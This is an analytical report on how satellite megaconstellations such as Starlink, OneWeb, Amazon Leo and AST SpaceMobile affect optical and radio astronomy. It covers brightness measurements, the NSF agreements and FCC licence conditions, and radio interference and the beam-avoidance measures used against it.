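Lowering the satellites makes them easier to see with the naked eye while they are sunlit. The mean apparent magnitude of the Minis went from 6.24 at 485 km to 5.97 at 450 km, just past the naked-eye threshold. The design did not get worse, because the Minis at both altitudes are equally bright at equal distance. In 2020 SpaceX promised to make its satellites generally invisible to the naked eye within a week of launch, and lowering them works against that.

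SpaceX had its own reasons to fly its satellites low. Signals take less time to reach users, and a dead satellite soon falls out of orbit. The company has to design for more drag, but it did not have to choose between its business and Rubin's interests. Lower orbits are therefore weak evidence that SpaceX made a sacrifice for astronomers, even though they probably help astronomers as much as some of the more burdensome measures.

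### The Direct-to-Cell reversal

In January 2024 SpaceX began launching Direct-to-Cell satellites, which are Minis with an extra antenna that connects to ordinary mobile phones. They orbit at about 350 km. *Brightness Characterization for Starlink Direct-to-Cell Satellites* (Mallama, Cole and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean magnitude of 4.62 from observations up to June 2024, brighter than the original Starlinks. At equal distance, the Direct-to-Cell satellites were 4.9 times as bright as other Minis.

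SpaceX replied that it was still testing the satellites and had not yet turned them to reduce reflections. The observers measured them again from July to December and reported in *Characterization of Starlink Direct-to-Cell Satellites In Brightness Mitigation Mode* (2025) that the mean magnitude had improved to 5.16. This supported SpaceX's explanation, but the satellites were still nearly as bright as the first ones, which averaged 5.05. Rayworth and colleagues saw the same reversal with their own cameras in late 2024.

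A Direct-to-Cell satellite in its dimmer mode is on average 1.2 magnitudes brighter than a normal Mini at 550 km. About 0.75 magnitudes of that difference remain when the two are compared at equal distance, and come from the satellite itself or the way it faces. The rest comes from the lower orbit. The satellites also spend more time in Earth's shadow, which gives astronomers some relief. But five years after the first launch, SpaceX had put satellites for a new service into orbit before applying its brightness measures, and those measures then offset only part of the added brightness.

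The next test of the brightness limit is SpaceX's much larger V3 satellites, which the company plans to build at a rate of 5,000 a year. SpaceX had deployed some by late September 2026, as Hearn (2026) reported in *SpaceX Deploys Powerful V3 Satellites Aimed at Low-Density ISPs Globally*. Hainaut had no measured magnitude for them in June, but warned that satellites of that size "could easily breach" the limit.

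### What other operators built

OneWeb's satellites are the faintest of the large fleets. Their mean magnitude of 7.85 is exactly the limit for their altitude of 1,200 km, so about half of the measurements are too bright. Distance partly explains their faintness, but Rayworth and colleagues found older satellites at similar or greater heights that look much brighter. OneWeb's satellites have also faded by about 0.4 magnitudes in five years, and even their operator could not explain why. But their high orbit also has the drawback of keeping them sunlit for most of the night.

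Amazon launched its first batch of Leo satellites in April 2025, almost five years after taking part in SATCON1. In normal operation the satellites have a mean magnitude of 6.44, which is brighter than the limit of 7.15 at their altitude of 630 km. For *Brightness Characterization and Modeling for Amazon Leo Satellites* (2026), Mallama, Cole and colleagues had to work out the design from Amazon's pictures and videos because the company had not published it. They concluded that the underside is partly mirrored and that the satellites reflect light much like the first generation of Starlink. Amazon told them it was working on making the satellites fainter, and it is setting up observatories to measure them. But later batches will fly 20 to 40 km lower and will look brighter unless the design improves.

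AST SpaceMobile, a US company, also connects satellites directly to phones, and its antennas are far larger than SpaceX's. Its prototype, BlueWalker 3, had a panel of 64 square metres and averaged magnitude 1.0 near the top of the sky, as bright as some of the brightest stars. Tilting the satellite later dimmed it to an average of 2.2, according to *BlueWalker 3 Redux* (2024). When the observers asked how the company planned to dim its satellites, it said it was committed to working with astronomers but gave no details.

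AST's newest design, BlueBird 6, has a panel of 223 square metres. From size alone, it should have been 1.4 magnitudes brighter than the previous model, but *BlueBird 6 is Fainter than Block 1 Satellites* (Mallama and Cole, 2026) reports that it was 0.55 magnitudes fainter, at magnitude 3.85. Mallama and Cole think that small antenna elements standing out from the panel intercept sunlight before it reaches the surface. The satellite is still 18 times brighter than the limit. AST has permission for only 248 satellites, but Hainaut calculates that even a moderate number this bright would seriously affect cameras like Rubin's.

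The two large Chinese fleets, Qianfan and Guowang, are planned to have about 14,000 and 13,000 satellites. In *Brightness of the Qianfan Satellites*, Mallama, Cole and colleagues (2024) could explain nearly all their observations by assuming the satellites had plain diffuse surfaces, which suggests that the operator had not used a mirror film like SpaceX's. Both fleets were still climbing when observers took the measurements below, so the satellites' magnitudes may differ in their final orbits.

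| Fleet | Altitude | Mean apparent magnitude | Limit | At 1,000 km | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb | 1,200 km | 7.85 | 7.85 | 7.05 | Mallama and Cole (2025) |
| Amazon Leo | 630 km | 6.44 | 7.15 | 6.81 | Mallama and colleagues (2026) |
| Qianfan | 955 km | 5.76 | 7.60 | 5.24 | Mallama and Cole (2025) |
| Guowang | 1,053 km | 5.07 | 7.71 | 4.21 | Mallama and Cole (2025) |
| BlueBird 6 | 500 km | 3.85 | 7.00 | 4.32 | Mallama and Cole (2026) |

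At equal distance, SpaceX's ordinary Minis are slightly fainter than OneWeb's satellites and about 15 times fainter than Guowang's.

### Why SpaceX made the effort

SpaceX says it works to make its satellites fainter because it believes in "the importance of a natural night sky" and wants to solve the problem for the whole industry. It has offered its mirror film and black paint to other operators at cost. Piero Benvenuti, then director of the IAU CPS, called its work "a real demonstration of corporate good citizenship" (quoted in Photonics Online, 2025). SpaceX also gave researchers laboratory measurements of how its surfaces reflect light. This partly answers a complaint in *Visibility Predictions for Near-future Satellite Megaconstellations* (Lawler, Boley and Rein, 2022) that companies generally do not publish the shapes and materials outsiders need to predict brightness before launch.

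Critics like Siegel doubted from the start that a company that kept launching satellites would put astronomy first, and SpaceX's record gives them some support. SpaceX dropped the visor when the visor blocked the lasers, and it launched Direct-to-Cell satellites before dimming them. It also stood to gain from cooperating, because it was seeking permission for a second generation of nearly 30,000 satellites. Its agreement with the NSF became part of that licence.

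Neither account is enough on its own. Reduced power and hotter components are real drawbacks, and a company interested only in publicity could have stopped at the visor. But SpaceX accepted these drawbacks only where it could design around them, and it did not give up a service or a larger satellite to reduce brightness. It could also experiment more easily than most operators, because it builds its own satellites and launches them often enough to test one design in orbit while preparing the next.

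Outside pressure probably mattered too. SpaceX was the first to launch a fleet this large and took most of the public criticism, while it needed more approvals from the FCC. Amazon and AST also need the FCC's permission, yet their satellites are brighter than SpaceX's ordinary Minis at the same distance. The FCC's power over licences therefore cannot by itself explain SpaceX's effort.

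## Writing the promises into agreements and licences

Four days after the first Starlink launch, Musk tweeted that SpaceX would "make sure Starlink has no material effect on discoveries in astronomy", according to a later Teslarati article. Taken literally, this was a sweeping promise to achieve a specific outcome. When SpaceX put its promises to optical astronomers into a written agreement three years later, it committed to far less.

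SpaceX made that agreement with the NSF. They had already signed one in 2019, but it covered only radio. According to the NSF, the 2019 agreement ensured that Starlink met international standards for protecting telescopes that observe at 10.6–10.7 GHz. SpaceX had little choice about negotiating it, because US rules require any operator of such a fleet that transmits in the neighbouring band to coordinate with a list of radio observatories before it starts, whereas no rule required SpaceX to do the same for visible light.

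The NSF and SpaceX signed an agreement in 2022, which the NSF announced in January 2023, covering both optical and radio astronomy. Its optical part follows a list of measures that the NSF had sent to the FCC in February 2022. The FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2022) quotes that list, and the agreement matches it down to the phrase "other ideas to be developed". The NSF therefore got every measure it had named into the agreement, but SpaceX promised only to work towards them.

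### What SpaceX agreed to do

The table sorts the clauses in the NSF's published summary by the kind of duty they create.

| Subject | What SpaceX agreed | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Optical and infrared telescopes | Cooperate "to the extent practicable" to reduce the harm | Effort |
| Brightness | Continue to work towards magnitude 7 or fainter | Effort |
| Altitude | Work towards orbits at about 700 km or lower | Effort |
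| Orbital data | Work towards publishing data that astronomers can use to plan observations | Effort |
| Astronomers' lasers | Analyse whether the lasers affect its satellites | Result |
| Radio telescopes | Keep its main beams off key US observatories while they observe | Result |
| Radio sites in polar regions | Coordinate with the NSF "to work to minimize" the harm | Effort |
| New problems | Work with the NSF as they arise | Effort |

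Of its promises, SpaceX most clearly kept the one about lasers. Astronomers at some observatories shine lasers into the sky to correct for atmospheric blurring, and they had to switch them off each time a Starlink satellite passed. SpaceX concluded that the lasers posed no risk to its satellites, so these interruptions could end. This helped astronomers and apparently required little of SpaceX.

According to the NSF's summary, the radio clause commits SpaceX to avoid pointing its main beams at telescopes they would interfere with, and only during observations. This is narrower than early reports suggested. SpaceNews described the clause as a promise not to transmit while passing over major radio observatories. The clause still goes further than the law required, because it also protects observations in bands that no rule reserves for astronomy. By the time of the announcement, SpaceX had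 tested the arrangement with radio astronomers at the Very Large Array in New Mexico and at Green Bank in West Virginia.

SpaceX had a good reason to promise more about radio than about light. An operator can steer a beam away from a telescope, but in 2022 nobody knew how to build a large satellite that stayed fainter than magnitude 7. Still, this uncertainty explains only some of the soft wording. SpaceX could have promised outright to fly below 700 km and to publish predictions of where its satellites would be, because it already did both. The NSF's summary includes these only among the recommendations that SpaceX will work towards.

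The summary also lists the mirror film, the black paint and the solar panel measures, but only as things that SpaceX "has developed", with no promise to keep using them. If the signed agreement is no stricter, SpaceX could drop any of them, as it had dropped the visor, and still comply as long as it kept looking for other ways to make its satellites fainter.

The signed text does not appear to be public. The summary gives no duration or penalty and does not specify whether either side may withdraw. The full agreement may cover these points, but outside astronomers cannot hold SpaceX to terms they cannot read. The NSF has no power over satellites, so if talks with SpaceX failed, its obvious recourse would be to complain to the FCC.

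### How the FCC tied the agreement to a licence

SpaceX argued from the beginning, in its application for the second generation of Starlink (SpaceX, 2020), that the FCC had no authority over reflected sunlight. In a letter in August 2022, it repeated that neither the FCC's rules nor any statute covered the matter. It attached a detailed account of its voluntary work on fainter satellites, including a manoeuvre that cut their available power by 25%.

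The FCC relied on its duty to grant a licence only when doing so serves the "public convenience, interest, or necessity", and did not claim a general power over satellite brightness. In April 2021, when it allowed SpaceX to lower its first-generation satellites, it had noted the company's commitments to astronomers and said it would monitor them.

The second generation of Starlink satellites brought more pressure. NASA warned that, with nearly 30,000 more of them, one could appear in every image from its asteroid surveys. Viasat, a rival satellite internet company, asked for an environmental review, and so did two campaign groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the International Dark-Sky Association.

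On 1 December 2022 the FCC released its decision, which approved 7,500 of the 29,988 satellites and deferred the rest. It required SpaceX to coordinate with the NSF "to achieve a mutually acceptable agreement" on optical astronomy. SpaceX also had to report by 1 January each year on two points:

- whether it had reached such an agreement
- what steps it had taken to reduce the harm, such as darkening its satellites, turning them or giving astronomers orbital data

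The FCC set no numerical limit on brightness, and it did not make SpaceX wait for an agreement before launching. It was much firmer on other subjects in the same licence. SpaceX must keep its satellites at or below 580 km, which is stricter than the 700 km in the NSF agreement. Before it uses one radio band, it must certify that it has updated its radio agreement with the NSF. If its failed satellites' combined time adrift in orbit exceeds 100 years, it must stop launching until the FCC approves a new plan. It forfeits a bond if it has not launched half of the fleet by December 2028.

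SpaceX would breach these conditions if it refused to negotiate with the NSF or did not file its report, and the FCC can suspend or revoke a licence. But a company that negotiates and files its report has complied, even if its satellites are brighter than magnitude 7.

Several astronomers had asked the FCC for more. Meredith Rawls of the University of Washington called SpaceX's measures "voluntary, insufficient, and in the case of Starlink Gen2, untested". Lawrence pointed out that the application did not predict how bright the new satellites would be. The Royal Astronomical Society wanted the FCC to delay approval until SpaceX had shown that it would meet the standards in an IAU report. That would have turned the promise into a duty to achieve a result. The FCC replied that SpaceX's work with the NSF should benefit astronomers in general, and that approving only a quarter of the satellites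 made the concerns less severe. It urged astronomers with specific worries to take them to SpaceX.

The FCC had some reason not to make approval depend on a magnitude that no large satellite had reliably reached. It is harder to see why the FCC did not at least require SpaceX to report measured magnitudes each year. The company clearly had such figures, because the FCC cited SpaceX's statement that its first-generation satellites had dimmed from an average magnitude of 4.99 to 6.48.

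The agreement also helped SpaceX avoid an environmental review. The FCC decided that its conditions and SpaceX's planned measures were "sufficient to avoid significant environmental effects", so it saw no need to review the effects on astronomy. In that passage it wrote that SpaceX had to "reach" an agreement with the NSF, but the condition only obliges SpaceX to coordinate with the aim of reaching one. The Dark-Sky Association appealed within a month, arguing that the FCC had broken environmental law, but a federal appeals court upheld the licence in 2024.

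It is therefore hard to say how voluntary the agreement was. According to SpaceNews, Richard Green, an astronomer at the University of Arizona, told a meeting of the American Astronomical Society in January 2023 that SpaceX had worked on it voluntarily just before the FCC issued the licence. No condition bound the company at that point. But it was negotiating with another federal agency while the FCC was deciding on its application, and that agency had already written to the FCC about the harm to telescopes.

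### Licence conditions that SpaceX calls voluntary

Another condition in the same licence shows more clearly how an offer became a duty. Satellites that burn up in the atmosphere can leave behind alumina, an aluminium compound that may damage the ozone layer. In a letter of 27 October 2022, SpaceX offered to explore with scientists ways of measuring the alumina, to use reasonable ones "to the extent practicable" and to report the findings. Five weeks later the FCC wrote into the licence that SpaceX "must follow its commitment" and repeated the offer almost word for word.

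The FCC made the promise binding but no more demanding. SpaceX's report of December 2025 shows how little such a duty can produce. According to Alta Grove's *SpaceX*, a news report on the filing, the company wrote that measuring uncontrolled re-entries was "extremely challenging" and that it would keep improving its predictions of where and when satellites come down. That response may be a fair account of a hard problem, and it also satisfies the condition.

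SpaceX still describes these duties as voluntary. In July 2026 it sent the FCC a status report "pursuant to its voluntary commitments as reflected in" several paragraphs of the 2022 order, including the one on the NSF agreement (SpaceX, 2026). The wording fits the company's view that the FCC has no authority over reflected light. Conceding that the condition is an ordinary legal duty would make it harder for SpaceX to contest a stricter one later. But the order uses the word "must", and SpaceX files the reports on the FCC's schedule.

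The reports are detailed where the FCC asked for numbers. In the six months to May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres to avoid collisions, and SpaceX listed each satellite it had begun to take out of orbit, with names and dates. The July report has no section on optical astronomy, because the FCC requires that information only once a year. According to Alta Grove, SpaceX stated in the December 2025 report that it had an agreement with the NSF and that lower orbits would help observatories.

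SpaceX was about to lower some 4,400 satellites from 550 to 480 km, giving safety as the reason. The FCC had asked for "any steps" that reduced the impact on astronomy, so SpaceX could count the lowering even though it was doing it anyway. An annual report with measured magnitudes would also have shown that the lowered satellites look brighter to the naked eye.

### What Amazon and AST SpaceMobile copied

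The FCC later used the same conditions for other companies. *Examples of Optical Astronomy Coordination Requirements in Satellite Authorizations*, a set of slides from February 2024 by Merissa Velez of the FCC and Ashley VanderLey of the NSF, quotes the licence for Amazon's Project Kuiper, since renamed Leo. That licence has almost the same wording as SpaceX's. By then the NSF had signed two agreements and was negotiating four more, some with operators of much smaller fleets. The slides describe the agreements as a list of best practices and "a commitment to work towards them".

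The NSF later published summaries of its agreements with Amazon and with AST SpaceMobile, which largely follow the one for SpaceX.

| Subject | SpaceX | Amazon | AST SpaceMobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Work towards magnitude 7 | Work towards the IAU's guidance | Work towards the IAU's guidance |
| Altitude | Work towards about 700 km or lower | Work towards 700 km or lower | Work towards 700 km or lower |
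| Lasers | Analysis finished, restrictions lifted | Analysis, then plans to ask for the restrictions to end | Analysis, then will consider ending them |
| Radio | Keep main beams off key observatories | Prevent harmful interference, and adjust beams where feasible | Prevent harmful interference, after field tests |
| Polar sites | Work to minimise harm | Not mentioned | Work to minimise harm if it serves those regions |

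Neither of the later summaries mentions magnitude 7, although it is part of the IAU's guidance. The three companies already meet the altitude clause, because Starlink, Amazon's satellites and AST's BlueBird 6 all fly below 700 km. The brightness clause does not distinguish between them either. BlueBird 6 is about ten times as bright as an ordinary Starlink V2 Mini at 550 km, yet AST and SpaceX can both truthfully say they are working towards the same guidance.

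Amazon's agreement includes technical work that its licence did not require. Amazon had launched two prototype satellites, one with features to make it fainter. Comparing the two in orbit shows how much fainter those features make it, which is better evidence than comparing different designs. Amazon also agreed to reduce its transmissions near radio observatories in two bands, using the beam-avoidance method developed with radio astronomers, but only "to the extent technically feasible".

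AST's agreement had to address a newer problem, satellites that connect directly to ordinary phones. Radio astronomers build their telescopes in remote places to get away from transmitters, but these satellites can reach those places too. AST and the NSF agreed to run field tests to find out how serious the interference is and what restrictions are needed. This postpones the hardest question, but it is a sensible approach when neither side has measured the technology's effects.

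Copying an existing agreement saves time, and it gave the NSF a contact at each company. The American Astronomical Society (2026) told the FCC in January that it was "extremely grateful" for the requirement to coordinate, and urged it to continue the practice. But neither of the later summaries contains a firmer promise on brightness than SpaceX's, even though astronomers had learned much more about the problem by then. The FCC also has not always required an NSF agreement. It approved a Reflect Orbital satellite with a large mirror without requiring one, as AIP's FYI reported in 2026.

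### Why a firm signs

Economists have studied similar agreements between polluters and governments. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a firm that can accept a voluntary agreement or refuse it and risk legislation. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of the law. A simplified version of their model, with a term added for reputation, fits the satellite operators. A firm signs if

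m < pR + r

Here m is the cost of the measures the company agrees to take, p is the chance that a binding rule follows if it refuses, R is what that rule would cost it, and r is the business or goodwill it would lose by refusing. The model assumes that signing removes the threat of the rule.

Suppose the measures cost 10, the rule would cost 40 and refusing does no harm to the firm's reputation. If the chance of a rule is 0.3, refusing has an expected cost of 12, so the firm signs. Signing and refusing cost the same when the chance is 0.25. If the chance is 0.05, refusing has an expected cost of only 2, so the firm declines. It would sign in that case only if refusing also cost it more than 8 in lost business or goodwill.

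Nobody outside SpaceX knows the real values, but the documents suggest which were large. A delay to the second generation would have been expensive. SpaceX (2023) told a Rubin conference that the new system was "critical to fulfilling customer orders". An environmental review could have caused such a delay, but the chance was probably modest because the FCC had already declined to require one in 2021. Signing also added little cost, because the agreement mostly recorded work already under way. SpaceX had announced its main measures in the summer of 2022 and designed its satellites around them.

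The cost of an agreement also depends on its contents, which matter more to astronomers than whether a firm signs. At a chance of 0.05, the firm in the example refuses measures that cost 10 but accepts a promise to try that costs 1. A firm facing a weak threat may therefore still sign, but promise less. Segerson and Miceli likewise found that the environmental benefit depends on the strength of the threat and on which side has more bargaining power. The NSF had little bargaining power because it could not withhold the licence and SpaceX could launch while they talked.

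Under the FCC's condition, a company that refused to negotiate with the NSF after December 2022 would have put its licence at risk, so it had a strong reason to sign something. But the FCC left the terms to the two parties, so the company had no comparable reason to accept a strict limit. This is probably why the NSF obtained agreements from companies with very different satellites, and why the brightness clauses are so similar and so weak. Honest doubt about whether magnitude 7 was achievable must also have played a part, but it cannot explain the equally weak wording on altitude.

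The model leaves out competition. A rule that binds every operator also raises rivals' costs, which a firm that has already paid for its own measures may welcome. In its July 2026 report SpaceX urged the FCC to make all operators publish the same data on the health of their fleets. It has not asked for a binding brightness limit, though its ordinary satellites are fainter at equal distance than those of most rivals. In March 2026 SpaceX (2026) still described magnitude 7 as a "goal" for its planned orbital data centres.

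A firm may also find that a promise it was right to make is no longer worth keeping if the threat of a rule fades after it signs. A company that needs further licences has more to lose from breaking a promise than one that already has all the permissions it wants. SpaceX had a reason to keep the FCC satisfied after 2022, because 22,488 of the satellites it had applied for were still waiting for approval. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves 7,500 More Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reported that the FCC approved another 7,500 in January 2026 and cited the company's commitments to astronomers in doing so.

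## Sharing orbital data and protecting radio telescopes

Making a satellite fainter usually means redesigning it, but operators can also help telescopes by changing how they run the satellites they already have. This requires the two sides to exchange data. Operators publish where their satellites will be, and some radio observatories now tell SpaceX where their telescopes will point.

### Where the satellites will be

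The US Space Force tracks objects in orbit and publishes their paths, and SpaceX publishes its own predictions for Starlink. SatChecker, a tool from the IAU CPS, uses both public and operators' data. An astronomer enters a place, a patch of sky and a time window, and gets a list of the satellites that will cross that patch. The astronomer can then wait, observe another target first, or check afterwards which satellite left a trail.

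*Space Situational Awareness and astronomical observations* (Peel, Dadighat and colleagues, 2026) reports that predicted satellite positions can be off by a few arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). Astronomers want them accurate to one arcsecond, a sixtieth of an arcminute. For a satellite overhead at 550 km, an error of three arcminutes is about 500 metres, which the satellite covers in less than a tenth of a second.

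Such a prediction is good enough to tell whether a satellite will cross a field of view as wide as Rubin's. But a trail is much narrower than the error in the prediction, so software still has to find it in the image before masking it. Accurate positions matter more to astronomers taking spectra, who may have no visible trail to search for.

Predictions also go out of date because drag from the thin air at these altitudes varies and operators move satellites to avoid collisions. SpaceX's satellites averaged roughly 20 avoidance manoeuvres each in the six months to May 2026, or about one every nine days. A manoeuvre can make earlier predictions wrong, so observers need fresh data shortly before an exposure and cannot plan around individual satellites weeks ahead.

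Even with perfect predictions, a telescope like Rubin could not efficiently avoid tens of thousands of satellites. Public orbital data is also incomplete. In *SNIFFLES I*, Indermuehle and Lourenço (2026) detected signals at known Starlink frequencies from objects with no published orbit. They think these were probably Starshield satellites, the military version of Starlink.

Publishing orbits takes SpaceX little extra work, because it has to calculate them anyway to avoid collisions. It also benefits when other operators know where its satellites are.

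### Why observatories no longer switch off their lasers for Starlink

The lasers that help telescopes correct for atmospheric blurring make sodium atoms about 90 km up glow like a star. A computer measures how the air distorts this artificial star and reshapes a mirror to compensate. But a laser could in principle damage a satellite's sensors, so observatories coordinated with the Laser Clearinghouse, a US military office, and blocked the beam when a protected satellite came near it.

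With a few hundred satellites this was a nuisance, but by December 2022 SpaceX had more than 3,000. After SpaceX did the analysis it had promised the NSF, the Clearinghouse dropped the coordination requirement for Starlink. Neither side has to do anything further to keep the benefit. Other fleets can still cause interruptions until their operators do the same analysis.

### Keeping transmissions away from radio telescopes

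Starlink sends internet data to customers at 10.7–12.7 GHz, directly above the 10.6–10.7 GHz band that the treaty rules protect for radio astronomy. No transmitter keeps its signal entirely within its channel, so some of it can spill into the protected band. The 2019 agreement therefore covered that band, and signing it also fulfilled a condition of SpaceX's first-generation licence.

*Unintended electromagnetic radiation from Starlink satellites detected with LOFAR* (Di Vruno, Winkel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the treaty gives radio astronomy its highest level of protection in only 1.6% of the spectrum below 4 GHz. In other bands, observatories had relied on remote sites and on quiet zones that restrict transmitters on the ground, but neither blocks signals from satellites.

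The National Radio Astronomy Observatory (NRAO) began testing with SpaceX in 2021. *Coordination efforts between NRAO & satellite constellation operators* (Nhan, 2024) reports that by November 2024 NRAO had carried out 26 coordinated tests at the Very Large Array, which it runs, and 14 at Green Bank. At first SpaceX simply kept its beams off the areas around the telescopes. In April 2023 the Green Bank telescope nevertheless recorded a very strong signal, which the team traced to a satellite passing close to the telescope's line of sight. The satellite's beams were serving customers elsewhere, but a radio telescope is so sensitive in the direction it points that even stray signal from the satellite registered strongly.

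SpaceX and NRAO then developed a method they call telescope boresight avoidance, after the boresight, the direction in which a telescope points. A satellite's response depends on how close to that line it will pass:

- Outside an agreed outer angle, it transmits normally.
- Inside the outer angle, it points its beams far from the telescope, typically 180 km away.
- Inside a smaller inner angle, it briefly stops transmitting to customers.

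*Toward Spectrum Coexistence* (Nhan, De Pree and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the last step in two sessions at Green Bank. In each, the telescope followed a point in the sky that SpaceX had picked because many satellites would pass near it. In October 2023, with avoidance off, 52 satellites passed between 0.06 and 2.96 degrees from the line of sight. In February 2024, 49 passed at similar distances, and SpaceX switched off the beams of any that came within 0.5 degrees. For passes within 0.5 degrees, the ratio of the signal in Starlink's channels to the signal in a clean channel at 9.6–9.8 GHz was at least 100 times lower with avoidance on.

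Only 11 of the 49 satellites had to stop transmitting. One that passed at 0.59 degrees, just outside the limit, still produced a clear signal. The tests also revealed narrow spikes of interference between Starlink's channels, and avoidance did not remove these spikes. SpaceX found the cause and wrote a software fix, though the team had yet to verify it.

These sessions showed that the method works when both sides prepare for it. SpaceX had chosen the targets and knew when the telescope would be observing, so the sessions did not show whether the method would work in everyday use. The data were also too coarse in time to follow a satellite's passage through the centre of the telescope's beam, which lasts a few tenths of a second.

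### Running it every day

For everyday use, SpaceX needed to know where each telescope was pointing, so NRAO built a system called Operational Data Sharing, which Nhan, De Pree and colleagues (2025) describe in *ODS*. Software takes the direction, time and frequency of each planned observation from the telescope's schedule and puts them in a secure database, usually within half an hour of the start. SpaceX reads the database and passes instructions to its satellites. Astronomers don't have to do anything. They can keep an observation secret, but then the satellites will not avoid it.

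SpaceX returns logs that show which satellites avoided the telescope, when, and whether they moved their beams or switched them off. In early 2025 the number of avoided passes rose roughly in line with observing time, as one would expect if the system worked. NRAO also picked one observation at random and found that the logged times matched both the public orbits and the telescope's own data. The logs list only the passes in which a satellite took action, so NRAO has to search its own data for passes in which a satellite failed to respond. By late 2024, NRAO had also run more than 40 tests without involving SpaceX.

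The Very Large Array has had this protection at 10.7–12.7 GHz since August 2024. NRAO lists it as active there since January 2025 at 1,990–1,995 MHz, the band Starlink uses to reach mobile phones, and since September 2025 in both bands at the ten telescopes of the Very Long Baseline Array. Green Bank, where the method was first shown to work, was still testing it in 2026. Observatories in Australia, California and Massachusetts have set up the same system themselves.

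The phone service makes avoidance more important, because its signals are stronger and telescopes see a wider patch of sky at lower frequencies. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) reports that satellites avoid the Allen Telescope Array in California about 50 times in a ten-hour observation. Without avoidance, each pass would make the telescope's whole band unusable for about 15 seconds, a total of about 12 minutes of lost data, even though the survey does not observe at the phone frequencies.

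### Why this has been easier to keep up than dimming

SpaceX gives up little by keeping its beams off radio telescopes. Software can already steer the beams within milliseconds, and the fleet is large enough for other satellites to serve the same customers. Nhan and colleagues, several of them SpaceX engineers, call the effect on coverage negligible. Making a satellite fainter, by contrast, leaves it with less power or hotter components for as long as it flies, and SpaceX has to solve the brightness problem again for each new design.

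Avoidance lets astronomers observe at frequencies that no rule reserves for them, and in return SpaceX can sell its service closer to their telescopes. Making satellites fainter, by contrast, brings SpaceX no new customers. SpaceX's coverage map had long excluded fixed addresses near the Very Large Array and in much of the National Radio Quiet Zone, an area of about 34,000 square kilometres around Green Bank. The company opened the area near the Very Large Array in September 2024, a month after avoidance began there. In October it started a one-year trial that offered home internet to 99.5% of the Quiet Zone's residents.

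Treaty rules helped start this cooperation, because SpaceX had to protect the 10.6–10.7 GHz band and so needed to talk to radio astronomers. But the rules do not explain why the cooperation went further. Nhan and colleagues note that no international rule requires avoidance, and much of its benefit lies outside the protected bands. The gains to both sides better explain the further cooperation.

Those gains depend on an operator's equipment and business. Some satellites cannot steer their beams quickly enough, and the only other operator on NRAO's list, AST SpaceMobile, had only reached an interim test. *Preserving your skies since 1988* (2023), a review by Europe's Committee on Radio Astronomy Frequencies, warned that large observatories were signing confidentiality agreements with operators, which could leave smaller observatories without the same solutions. The published data format for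 Operational Data Sharing partly addresses this concern because any observatory can build its own version, but each still needs to test it with the operator.

Avoidance will also protect less as fleets grow. *Quiet Skies Report* (2025) reports a reduction of up to 25 decibels, a factor of about 300, for the widest setting on a prototype antenna. But satellites outside the agreed angles keep transmitting, and a telescope picks up a little signal from every direction. *SkyShare* (2026) points out that the current method never checks whether the total stays below the international limit. *Towards Genuine Coexistence* (2026) simulates fleets of up to 2 million satellites. With 300,000 satellites, switching off transmissions within 5 degrees of the line of sight would still bring one band within the limit for networks of widely separated telescopes. It would not help a single dish measuring faint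 emission over a broad band, because most of the interference there comes from satellites far from where the dish is pointing.

### Radio noise that the agreements did not foresee

Satellites also emit radio waves by accident, because any electrical circuit gives off some radiation. On a satellite, it can leak from power supplies, computers or wiring. This leakage isn't confined to a channel or to a beam that operators can steer. The 2019 and 2022 agreements focused on intentional transmissions, and the 2022 agreement covered leakage only through SpaceX's general promise to work with the NSF on new problems.

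Di Vruno and colleagues found the leakage with LOFAR, a large low-frequency radio telescope centred in the Netherlands. In 2022 they observed 68 Starlink satellites at 110–188 MHz, far below the frequencies Starlink uses for internet service. They detected radiation from 47 of them that they attributed to the satellites themselves. SpaceX's published orbits helped them match the signals to satellites. They excluded one signal, at 143.05 MHz, because it was a reflection of a French radar.

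The broadband part of the leakage measured 0.1 to 10 janskys, the unit astronomers use for the strength of radio sources. To judge whether this was too much, the team simulated the first Starlink fleet of 4,408 satellites and calculated how much each could leak before the total exceeded the international limit for transmissions in a protected band at 150.05–153 MHz. The satellites they had observed leaked roughly 8 to 500 times that much power (9 to 27 decibels more).

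SpaceX's second-generation Starlink satellites leaked more radio noise than the first. *Bright unintended electromagnetic radiation from second-generation Starlink satellites* (Bassa, Di Vruno and colleagues, 2024) reports two hours of observations from July 2024. At 110–188 MHz, the team detected all 97 Starlinks that crossed the telescope's view. In the protected band, emissions from V2 Minis were on average 32 times stronger than those from the first generation at equal distance, and emissions from the Direct-to-Cell version were 5 times stronger. Between 56 and 66 MHz, where the team did not detect the older satellites, the new ones reached 1,300 janskys. Some narrow spikes from the older satellites had disappeared, but Bassa and colleagues considered this "completely negated" by the stronger broadband noise.

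Lower orbits make the problem worse. Bassa and colleagues calculate that the signals are 30% to 130% stronger on the ground when satellites fly at 360 to 482 km instead of 550 km. Lowering the orbits, which helps Rubin, therefore harms low-frequency radio telescopes. In January 2026 the American Astronomical Society raised this with the FCC when SpaceX applied to fly 15,000 more satellites at 320 to 340 km.

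The noise also reaches one of the quietest radio sites on Earth, in Western Australia, where astronomers are building the low-frequency half of the Square Kilometre Array. *The Growing Impact of Unintended Starlink Broadband Emission on Radio Astronomy* (Grigg, Tingay and Sokolowski, 2025) analyzes about 29 days of data recorded there with a prototype station that images the whole sky at once. The team detected 1,806 Starlink satellites, more than a quarter of those in orbit, including 703 in the protected band at 150.05–153 MHz. Most of the detected signals were leakage, though some were deliberate transmissions. In the worst datasets, nearly 30% of images contained a detectable Starlink satellite.

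One of the new telescope's main goals is to detect hydrogen from the time of the first stars, whose signal is so faint that even a thousandth of a jansky of interference could hide it. Grigg and colleagues measured an average of 93 janskys from Starlink across the sky. That is about 100,000 times higher, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the analysis would filter out some of the noise.

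Indermuehle and Lourenço later extended the search to higher frequencies, using an Australian telescope to make 4,629 observations of satellites from four fleets between 1 and 26 GHz. They counted 2,345 detections, from Starlink, OneWeb and China's Guowang, though the total includes deliberate transmissions and their by-products as well as leakage. At 2,700 MHz, on the edge of a protected band, they found leakage in 10 of 13 observations of one type of V2 Mini. They detected nothing from Amazon's satellites, which were not yet in service.

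### How SpaceX responded, and what the treaty covers

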